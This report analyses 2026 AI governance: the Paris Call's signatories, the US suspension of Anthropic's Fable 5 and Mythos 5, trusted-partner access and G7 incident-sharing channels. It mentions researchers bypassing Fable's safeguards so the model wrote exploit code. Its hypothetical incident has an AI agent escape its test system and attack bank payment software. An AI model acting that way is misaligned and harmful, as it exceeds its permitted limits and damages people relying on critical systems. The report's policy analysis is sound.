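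So the G7's code had a presence at New Delhi, though nothing in the declaration shows it. The arrangement is fragile because it relied on one G7 government that regards the process as its own, and on an organisation that already had staff working on it.

### The Paris Call, November 2026

President Macron hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including heads of government, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). States and companies signed the resulting declaration together, whereas at Seoul they had signed separate texts.

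The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the work its signatories are building on, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments, the AI meeting at the G7's Evian summit, a UN Security Council meeting of 23 September and a separate "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". No earlier text had presented the G7's work and the Seoul commitments as parts of one effort. But a company can sign the Paris Call without having applied the Hiroshima code, reported to the OECD or published a Seoul framework, and signing does not commit it to do any of these.

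**Evaluation and risk management.** Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework will include shared technical standards and test methods, with a focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. The signatories see a role for the international network of AI institutes in making results comparable. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would be an advance on the OECD reports, in which companies rarely give test scores. The signatories did not decide who would write the framework or when it should be ready.

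**Responsibility.** The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. This is the firmest sentence in the declaration, but it covers only standards that a national authority has "established or recognized", so developers in a country without such standards have nothing to comply with. Governments recognise a need for laws that set out who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

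Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is a useful addition, because none of the Hiroshima code's eleven actions deals specifically with this. But it applies only to operations "within their control", and a developer that releases a model's weights cannot switch off the copies that other people run. For those open models, the developers only "acknowledge" the danger that someone will strip out the safeguards. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with their existing practices, so a company that already limits outside access could argue that it need not change anything.

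**Information sharing and early warning.** The signatories committed to sharing information and described rapid alert systems as essential, but they were more tentative about the details. They see value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information on serious ones, and they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments made a clearer promise to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who should be able to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

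CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration was weak. The criticism is fair as far as enforcement goes, because the declaration sets no common limit on risk, sets no deadline and names no body to follow up. The published versions also differ slightly. The French and Dutch governments' texts include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it.

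### Who signed the Paris Call

The Canadian version has the first list of signatories, which remained open to new endorsements:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, along with Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs
- four civil society signatories: LawZero (Yoshua Bengio's organisation), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French research institute

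By the next morning the list had changed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, four of them in the G7. It drops Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation. The three additions are somewhat uncertain, because Stanciuc still counted six states that evening, and the British account of the meeting, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), describes the prime minister's part in it but doesn't mention a signature.

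Three G7 members, the United States, Germany and Italy, are on neither list. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Its position at New Delhi may explain why, since the Paris Call endorses regulation, official oversight and clearer liability. Germany and Italy do not appear to have given a public reason. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed despite having the same duties under EU law, so those duties are an unconvincing explanation. The EU is also on neither list, although it had joined the declarations at all four summits.

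Some companies signed although their governments did not, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in the United States, Black Forest Labs in Germany and Domyn in Italy. Five of the ten companies that signed had also made the Seoul commitments. One of them, Mistral AI, has yet to deliver the safety framework and the OECD report it had already promised, and its signature should not count for much until it does. Google and Meta, which both signed at Seoul, did not sign this time, and neither did China or its developers.

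### What the G7 signatures show

The table counts only the seven G7 states, without the EU.

| Text | G7 states that signed | G7 states absent | Other states | Reference to the Hiroshima process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 7 | None | 21 | None by name |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 7 | None | 3 | Support for putting the code into practice |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 7 | None | 20 | None |
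| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 5 | United Kingdom, United States | 53 | One item in a long list |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 7 | None | 83 | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026, first list | 2 | Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States | 4 | First of the foundations named |
| Paris Call, Dutch list of 10 November | 4 | Germany, Italy, United States | 5 | The same |

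All seven G7 members signed again at New Delhi, even though the same American administration had refused to sign in Paris, so the change of president in Washington cannot fully explain the earlier split. The content of the texts also mattered, since the seven agreed when the text required almost nothing of them but divided over the more demanding Paris Call.

Britain's record fits this less well. In 2025 it declined to sign the Paris text, saying there was too little in it on national security and global governance. The New Delhi text, a year later, has even less on both, so the reasons Britain gave in 2025 were probably incomplete. It may have preferred not to sign without the United States, though no British official said so.

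Signature counts are a poor measure of cooperation in other respects. A signature counts the same whether a government has promised to build a testing framework or taken note of a playbook. The United States refused to sign in Paris but stayed in the network of AI institutes, so a missing signature does not mean that technical work has stopped. The Paris Call is only a few weeks old and still open for signature, and its low count partly reflects how little time governments have had.

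### Choices for an organiser when members disagree

India chose a weak text that everyone could sign. An argument for this is that it keeps both the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, involved. A common text also makes it easier for officials to propose a working group or a side meeting, as Japan and the OECD did at New Delhi, and a broad first text can give cautious governments time to become comfortable with the subject. But such a text gives developers no reason to change anything, and ministers may mistake the long list of signatories for progress.

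In November 2026, France instead sought a stronger text from whoever was willing to sign. G7 texts need the agreement of every member, so a single reluctant government could have weakened or blocked this one. Macron avoided that problem by inviting states and companies individually. Companies could join even when their own governments would not, and others can sign later. This approach works well for tasks that a few capable participants can do by themselves, such as developing a test. It works much less well for warnings about dangerous incidents, because a warning system without the United States, China, Google or Meta would miss too much. A public list of signatories also shows the G7's divisions, which can make the governments that did not sign more defensive.

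An organiser can also publish a chair's summary instead of negotiating a declaration. No government then has to refuse to sign, and officials can spend their time on technical work that does not need a leader's signature. A summary can also include ideas that governments would never agree to in a negotiation. The British summary at Bletchley, for example, included the proposal that developers should prove a model safe before releasing it. But governments can disown a summary they never approved, and most hosts want to show that their guests agreed on something.

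A weak common text is good enough if the organiser's aim is to keep rivals talking. To change what developers do, the organiser should accept a shorter list of signatories and use that freedom to set a deadline and name a body to check the results. France accepted a shorter list in November but didn't set a deadline or name a body to check the results. Hosts can also combine the approaches, as South Korea and Britain did at Seoul with separate texts for leaders, ministers and companies.

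Britain will have to make this choice during its G20 presidency in 2027. It wants international agreement on AI safeguards before it passes its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing". Britain would start from four general principles, covering transparency, risk management and human control, and then seek consensus on technical standards. A coalition of the willing can leave out governments that object, but a G20 consensus needs the agreement of every member, including the United States and China.

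## Settling who may use frontier models: the Evian summit of 2026

Three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian in June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's new AI models. The G7 had spent years discussing how developers should behave, but at Evian the other members also had to ask the United States for access to the technology.

### From release to shutdown in three days

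In April, Anthropic had given an earlier version of its Mythos model only to selected companies and agencies, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under this scheme, called Project Glasswing, they could use the model to repair their own systems. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access as well, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

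On 9 June the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

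At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. The EU lost the access it had been offered days earlier.

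Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit. These were the company's own tests of its own product, but if the results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

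### A licence requirement, not an executive order

The order was an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department's export control bureau uses such letters to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. An American official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Kirton (2026) wrote incorrectly in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that President Trump had signed an executive order.

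The confusion probably comes from a real executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The order required agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. It also states that it creates no mandatory licensing, as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out.

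The distinction matters to allies because a letter to one company needs no public notice and can take effect within hours. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State Department, where allies would normally take a complaint, therefore had no formal say.

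The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world. The law firm also questioned whether using a model remotely is an export, because the user receives answers but not the model. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

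The government's best reply is probably that a rival can use distillation, training its own model on another model's answers, to gain some of that model's abilities without having a copy of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and still finds the department's reading a considerable stretch. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

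### The same skill for defenders and attackers

A hospital or bank can use a model like Mythos to find and patch weaknesses in its software, but attackers could use the same ability to shut down hospitals or freeze payment networks, as the Brennan Center explains. A developer often cannot tell from a request which use is intended, because a bank's security team and a gang that has copied the bank's software could both ask the model to "find the flaws in this code." In those cases, the user's identity matters more than the request, and governments have strong views about which foreigners to trust.

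Timing also matters, because a country whose banks get the model late has to defend them against attackers who may already have something similar. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that no European bank had access to Mythos on 16 June.

The American case for restriction rests on the risk of diversion, in which a model reaches hostile intelligence services through an apparently harmless user. Each additional user abroad is another possible route. Kessler said the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". If officials believed someone could get past the safeguards, they also had a reason to act before consulting anyone.

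But nationality is a crude measure of that risk, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass and a German bank's security staff were unlikely to attack anybody. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

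European leaders appealed mainly to American interests. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that the European and American financial systems are interconnected, which implies that an attack on European banks could also hurt American ones. Diplomats added that allies with the best models could defend themselves better against China, as The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported. President Macron made the commercial argument that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

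According to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". The order shut out Japanese users on the same terms, so Japan had the same practical interest in access, but the Europeans and Carney made most of the public arguments for it.

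These arguments are strongest as a case for giving access to people who protect critical systems and to government testers. They give weaker support to German chancellor Friedrich Merz's broader claim that the technology's potential should be available to all countries, because wider access increases the risk of diversion. Excluding testers is the hardest to justify. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the evidence that everyone, including Americans, needs in a crisis.

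### Trusted partners and the leaders' lunch

At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, delegates from several countries raised with Lutnick the idea of exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban so that they could use the most advanced American models. Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that the partners could be countries or companies, but did not explain who would choose them or what they would have to promise in return. The diplomats also said they expected no statement on the subject. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory.

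The leaders held a working lunch with AI executives on the last day. France had invited twelve technology leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Smaller developers came from the other G7 states: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. Sarvam AI came from India, a guest country. Kirton counts this as the second formal session between G7 leaders and business figures at a summit, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

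Altman urged the leaders to take charge of AI governance. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told them, adding that "the citizens of the free world make the rules". He did not specify which citizens, and only one government at the table could decide whether Anthropic's models became available again.

Accounts of the talks differ. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron led talks with leaders and executives on using trusted partners to deploy the models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders did not discuss the American directive and reached no firm conclusions. Both accounts could be right if the leaders discussed future access but avoided the directive itself, as The National had expected the Europeans to do. After the summit, there were reports of a US-led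 coalition on AI.

The leaders adopted nine statements, none of them about access to models. In one, published by the G7 Research Group, they asked finance ministers and cyber experts to look further into frontier models. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) said the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies would set common standards for such models, and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

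### How foreign access returned

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so they were not the partners the diplomats had in mind. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the exemption also covered their foreign employees, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

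| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks under way on other partners at home and abroad |

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the American government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company and the government settled these terms between themselves. Pressure from Evian may have helped, but it probably wasn't decisive, since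 the list of 26 June included no allies.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". It was also incomplete for the EU. The EU already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but on 1 July a Commission spokesperson was still looking forward to talks with Anthropic about Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

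The phrase "trusted partners" remained in use in an American programme that gives selected companies access to new models before the public, but no comparable G7 scheme for countries followed. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of such partners, and waited until July for approval of a general release. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported later that month that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. The administration reportedly completed its framework for these decisions in August but did not publish it. By September, firms were competing for places without knowing how the programme worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

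### The dispute over British testing

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, two days after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and made it available only to some American organisations.

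A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The official also said that the request was made "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The security argument is reasonable for a model that finds unknown flaws, since the United States would want time to repair its own software. It is less convincing as a reason to delay access for a small group of government testers, who could help find problems during that time. The institute had worked on Fable 5 before its release, apparently without delaying the American review.

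The request also exposed a weakness in the Bletchley testing plan, which relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. This time the developers' home government was the obstacle, and Britain had no legal right to the models.

The administration then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news, without comment from the White House or the companies. Two days later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the points the unpublished framework left unclear. If the reversal holds, British testers can work with American developers again, but only while the US government allows it.

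### Choices in designing an access scheme

The United States could approve access to frontier models by country or by organisation. Approving whole countries would let allied governments decide which of their banks and hospitals needed a model most, but one careless government could let in many unsafe users. Approving organisations one by one gives the United States more control, but it is slow and favours large firms with lobbyists in Washington. A sensible compromise would let each ally nominate organisations that run critical systems, subject to security conditions agreed with the United States. Checking organisations is also more practical than checking passports, as the shutdown of 12 June showed.

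Who may use a model can depend on which version it is. With Fable and Mythos, for example, the version with stronger safeguards is open to a wider group of users. Government testers, unlike a bank, may need a version with few safeguards to learn what the model can do, but they can work in small numbers under strict security.

**Rules and appeals.** RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what an excluded user can do about it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under public rules. The American executive order relies on a classified threshold. Some secrecy is justified, since attackers could learn from a detailed threshold what a model can do, but secrecy about who may apply or how to challenge a refusal is much harder to justify.

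A bank that relies on a model for its defence needs to know when a government may suspend its access. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. It would measure how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. Governments would need to set the final scale, because developers have an interest in making suspension rare.

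**Open models.** No scheme of this kind can control open models, whose weights are published. The American framework excludes them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If allies cannot rely on American models, some will turn to Chinese open ones. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

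### Bargaining with a single supplier

A G7 member's power to block a text gives it little leverage in a dispute over access, because the United States can withhold a model without anyone's agreement. The other members have to offer the United States something in return for access.

They do have things to offer, including a large market, intelligence about attacks and a place in the AI supply chain. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals. They could have tried to make access to the models a condition of joining, but joined while the White House was still restricting it. Macron's warning about lost customers matters over several years but much less in a two-week crisis, because a company cannot quickly replace a model that has no equal.

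Dependence could also affect regulation, because the Commission has to enforce the AI Act against companies whose models European banks and agencies want to use. Its spokesperson told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", but a government that can withdraw a model could use that power to press the Commission to negotiate.

Most G7 members have responded by investing in technological sovereignty, the ability to use and develop AI without another state's permission. The Commission proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies, and planned large computing centres. British firms including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Canada offered to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest suppliers. Cohere, which had bought the German company Aleph Alpha, wanted to extend its partnerships across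 the G7.

Even a weaker domestic model would make a sudden cut-off less damaging and so improve these countries' bargaining position. It would not replace Mythos soon, since critics say Europe is years behind its American rivals. Many sovereign projects will also depend on American chips or cloud services, so Washington would keep some influence. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) expects members to pursue independence and cooperation at the same time. That is sensible, though spending on several national models may leave less money for the shared testing that all of them need.

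### Progress without a text, or no result

Bitter considers the substance of Evian's digital work more important than the number of commitments. He points to the session with executives and the leaders' agreement on sharing data and common standards for assessing AI models. Macron predicted progress on access within weeks, and Fable returned worldwide two weeks later. The lack of a text may have helped by letting the American government give way without appearing to yield to pressure from its allies.

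The case that the summit produced no result is stronger on access. The leaders left without criteria, a list of partners or a promise of notice before the next suspension. Anthropic won back its foreign users through its own talks with Washington, and Kessler told Congress in July that the government still had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Britain, a G7 member with an experienced testing institute, should have been among the first to benefit from any understanding reached at Evian, but three months later it was waiting for Mythos 5.1.

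## Sharing information on risks and incidents between governments

At Evian, G7 leaders agreed that their officials should share more information about AI risks, but did not settle who could use American frontier models (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The G7 has no single procedure for reporting a dangerous model or a serious incident to other members. Four groups of officials from different ministries and agencies could each handle part of this work, and in 2026 ministers began to discuss how to connect them.

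### What the leaders asked for at Evian

The request is one paragraph of a leaders' statement on the world economy, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported. The G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group, made up of specialists from financial authorities, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate" in light of what frontier models can now do. And they encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

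Finance was a sensible place to start because banks are obvious targets for anyone with a model that finds flaws in software, and many depend on the same few technology suppliers. But the leaders set no deadline and did not ask for a report back. Specialists in bank security are also not well qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The finance ministers have since planned more practical work: tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through what each of them would do in an invented crisis. On 16 October, the day after the ministers met central bank governors in Bangkok, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold such exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Officials did not announce a date. The Cyber Expert Group has some experience of this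 kind of work, having completed a simulation of a large cyberattack across G7 countries on 18 May.

Exercises are an easy way to find out, for example, that a central bank is not legally allowed to pass a bank's report to another ministry. Governments will learn less from them if only finance officials take part, because some of the worst delays are likely to occur when information passes from one group of officials to another.

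### The chair's statement of 20 October

The digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on the Evian summit, with France in the chair. France issued the result on AI as a chair's statement instead of a joint declaration. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation, and the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement in detail.

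The statement divides the risks of frontier models into two kinds. One comes from cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The other is misuse by malicious people to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The G7 digital ministers had named the same types of misuse in May, also without mentioning nuclear weapons.

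The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage of a model's life, including before release. They saw their countries' approaches as already converging, with different laws moving towards similar results. France then recorded a need for a coordinated and converging approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents, and to sharing information about them. Convergence matters here because a warning is useful only if the sender and the receiver mean roughly the same thing by "a serious incident". Three weeks later, the Paris Call still left a shared definition of that term to be agreed.

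The statement points to existing bodies for the practical work, including the international network of AI institutes, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima reporting framework and standards organisations such as ISO. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily.

The ministers also considered ways to strengthen coordination within the G7. One option was a dedicated high-level group to help the different tracks work together, including when a serious problem with a frontier model develops quickly and affects several tracks. They did not decide to create the group, and the statement does not specify who would sit in it, who could call a meeting or what it could do.

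### The four existing channels

France listed four existing G7 channels in a footnote to the statement.

**The digital and technology working group** prepares the digital ministers' meetings. The footnote does not describe its members, but the ministers it serves are responsible for AI policy, such as Canada's minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. The group has mostly produced texts. Attendance at the ministers' meetings also varies. Invited countries and international organisations joined the Montreal meeting of December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025). In October 2026, France limited the session on AI security to the G7 members and the OECD, and invited five other countries only for the discussion of children's safety. A channel for confidential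 warnings would need to limit attendance in the same way every time.

**The cybersecurity working group** brings together national cybersecurity agencies and centres. In May 2026 it published a minimum list, negotiated by Germany and Italy, of what a "software bill of materials" for AI should contain (G7, 2026). A software bill of materials lists the components of a system, so if someone finds a flaw in one component, an organisation can quickly check whether its own AI systems contain it.

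**The Cyber Expert Group**, part of the finance track under France's presidency, consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. It had looked at AI before Mythos appeared. In a statement that HM Treasury (2025) published that October, the group encouraged governments to follow developments, work with companies and academics, and address new cybersecurity risks early.

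**The Ise-Shima Cyber Group** is named after the site of the 2016 G7 summit in Japan and is part of the foreign affairs track. Foreign ministries are the natural contact when an attacker may be working for another government or when states outside the G7 need to be warned.

These four groups include most of the officials who would need to know about an incident. But no single group has all the information, and an official who wants to warn all of them has no common point of contact.

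### A hypothetical incident

In a hypothetical case, an American company releases a new model, and a Canadian firm uses it to run an AI agent that tests software. The agent escapes from the test system and starts to exploit an unknown flaw in a payment program. Banks in France, Japan and the United Kingdom use the same program, and within hours some of their transfers fail, although nobody told the agent to attack the banks.

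The developer might be the first to suspect its model, because of its own monitoring, and it would probably tell the American government first. The other governments would more likely notice failed payments first, without knowing that AI was involved.

| Channel | What its members might hear first | What they could do at home | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Expert Group | Banks report failed transfers to their supervisors | Tell banks to isolate the program or use backup systems | Supervisors may not know the cause, and banks' reports are confidential |
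| Cybersecurity working group | The Canadian firm or the program's maker reports the flaw | Publish technical warnings and help with repairs | Agencies may withhold details until a repair is ready, so as not to help attackers |
| Digital and technology working group | The developer or the American government names the model | Ask the developer to restrict it, or demand information where the law allows | Most members have little power over a foreign developer |
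| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Other ministries ask whether a foreign state is responsible | Contact other governments and warn states outside the G7 | Diplomats may wait for firm evidence of who is behind it |

Supervisors could protect the banks, and cybersecurity agencies could help close the flaw, but neither could stop the model. The developer could switch it off, and the American government would be best placed to make the developer do so.

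The most damaging delay could come before any of the four groups was fully informed. Officials in Washington might want to repair American systems before telling allies, as they did when they asked developers to hold back new models from British testers. Meanwhile, officials in Tokyo might be treating the failed payments as an ordinary fault, and those in London might be looking for a criminal gang.

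A high-level group could help if one of its members could call the others on the same day and ask whether their separate problems had a common cause, but it could do little about a government that had decided to withhold information.

### Canada's proposal for a technology stability board

At the leaders' lunch with AI executives in Evian, Sam Altman proposed a new forum where countries could set standards together, according to OpenAI's account (Hemmadi, 2026). In the same account, Mark Carney, a former governor of the central banks of Canada and England, compared it to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, also described a consensus at the lunch on aligning standards between democracies.

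Carney returned to the comparison in September, saying that a similar global body for "technology stability" would make sense. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed an international "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts that day, and AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), the board would evaluate AI models before release.

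This is a different job from the one Altman described. A standards forum can work from papers and meet a few times a year, while a board that evaluates unreleased models needs technical staff, secure computers and developers' permission. But Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* points out that industry standards usually deal with technical questions, such as how a model connects to other software, and rarely with how the technology affects the people and businesses that depend on it. Brookings wants the G7 to accept the executives' offer, but extend the standards to companies' behaviour and make them enforceable.

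The other members have shown little public enthusiasm. BNN Bloomberg's report on Solomon's talks included no endorsement from another government. The closest thing to a collective reply is the October chair's statement, which emphasizes existing bodies and a possible group inside the G7. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October, during a visit by Solomon to London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). The partnership gives the two countries a direct channel, but it is not evidence that Britain supports the board.

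As 春夏冬 observes, Japan has a reason to prefer existing arrangements. It can bring the Hiroshima process to them as it stands, whereas a new institution would start a contest over design and leadership. American support looks unlikely, since G20 innovation ministers meeting in the United States in September urged countries to avoid rules that hinder innovation, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026).

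### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis. It brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions, groups of regulators and committees of central bank experts. It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, hosts the FSB's secretariat in Basel (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

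Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) tell each other about threats they have noticed, and a committee compares these with other dangers. In the spring of 2026, Claims Journal reported that the FSB was gathering what members knew about the risks of the AI model Mythos to pass on to its network of regulators and central bankers. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the committee, said the aim was that "everybody is working with the right information". Regulators outside the United States were worried because their financial systems had little access to the model. The FSB could share information but could not give its members the means to test Mythos themselves.

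When a risk needs a common response, the FSB writes recommendations or guidance. On 10 June 2026, it opened a consultation on good practice for financial firms that adopt AI, and it had a final version ready for the G20 finance ministers' meeting of 15 October. National authorities decide how to apply this guidance under their own laws.

Members also review whether they have put the recommendations into practice. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) delivered a review of its rules on crypto-assets in October 2025. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that another review, presented a year later and covering public money for failing banks, found gaps in what members had done. A critical review can embarrass a government, but the FSB cannot make it act. The FSB reports that its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, has warned that incomplete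 reforms leave the system open to shocks.

### Bailey's warning to the G20

In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, dated 28 August 2026, Bailey (2026) warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of the risks from frontier AI. His most immediate concern about AI was that the new models might change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and so damage confidence across the financial system, especially because many firms rely on a few outside suppliers.

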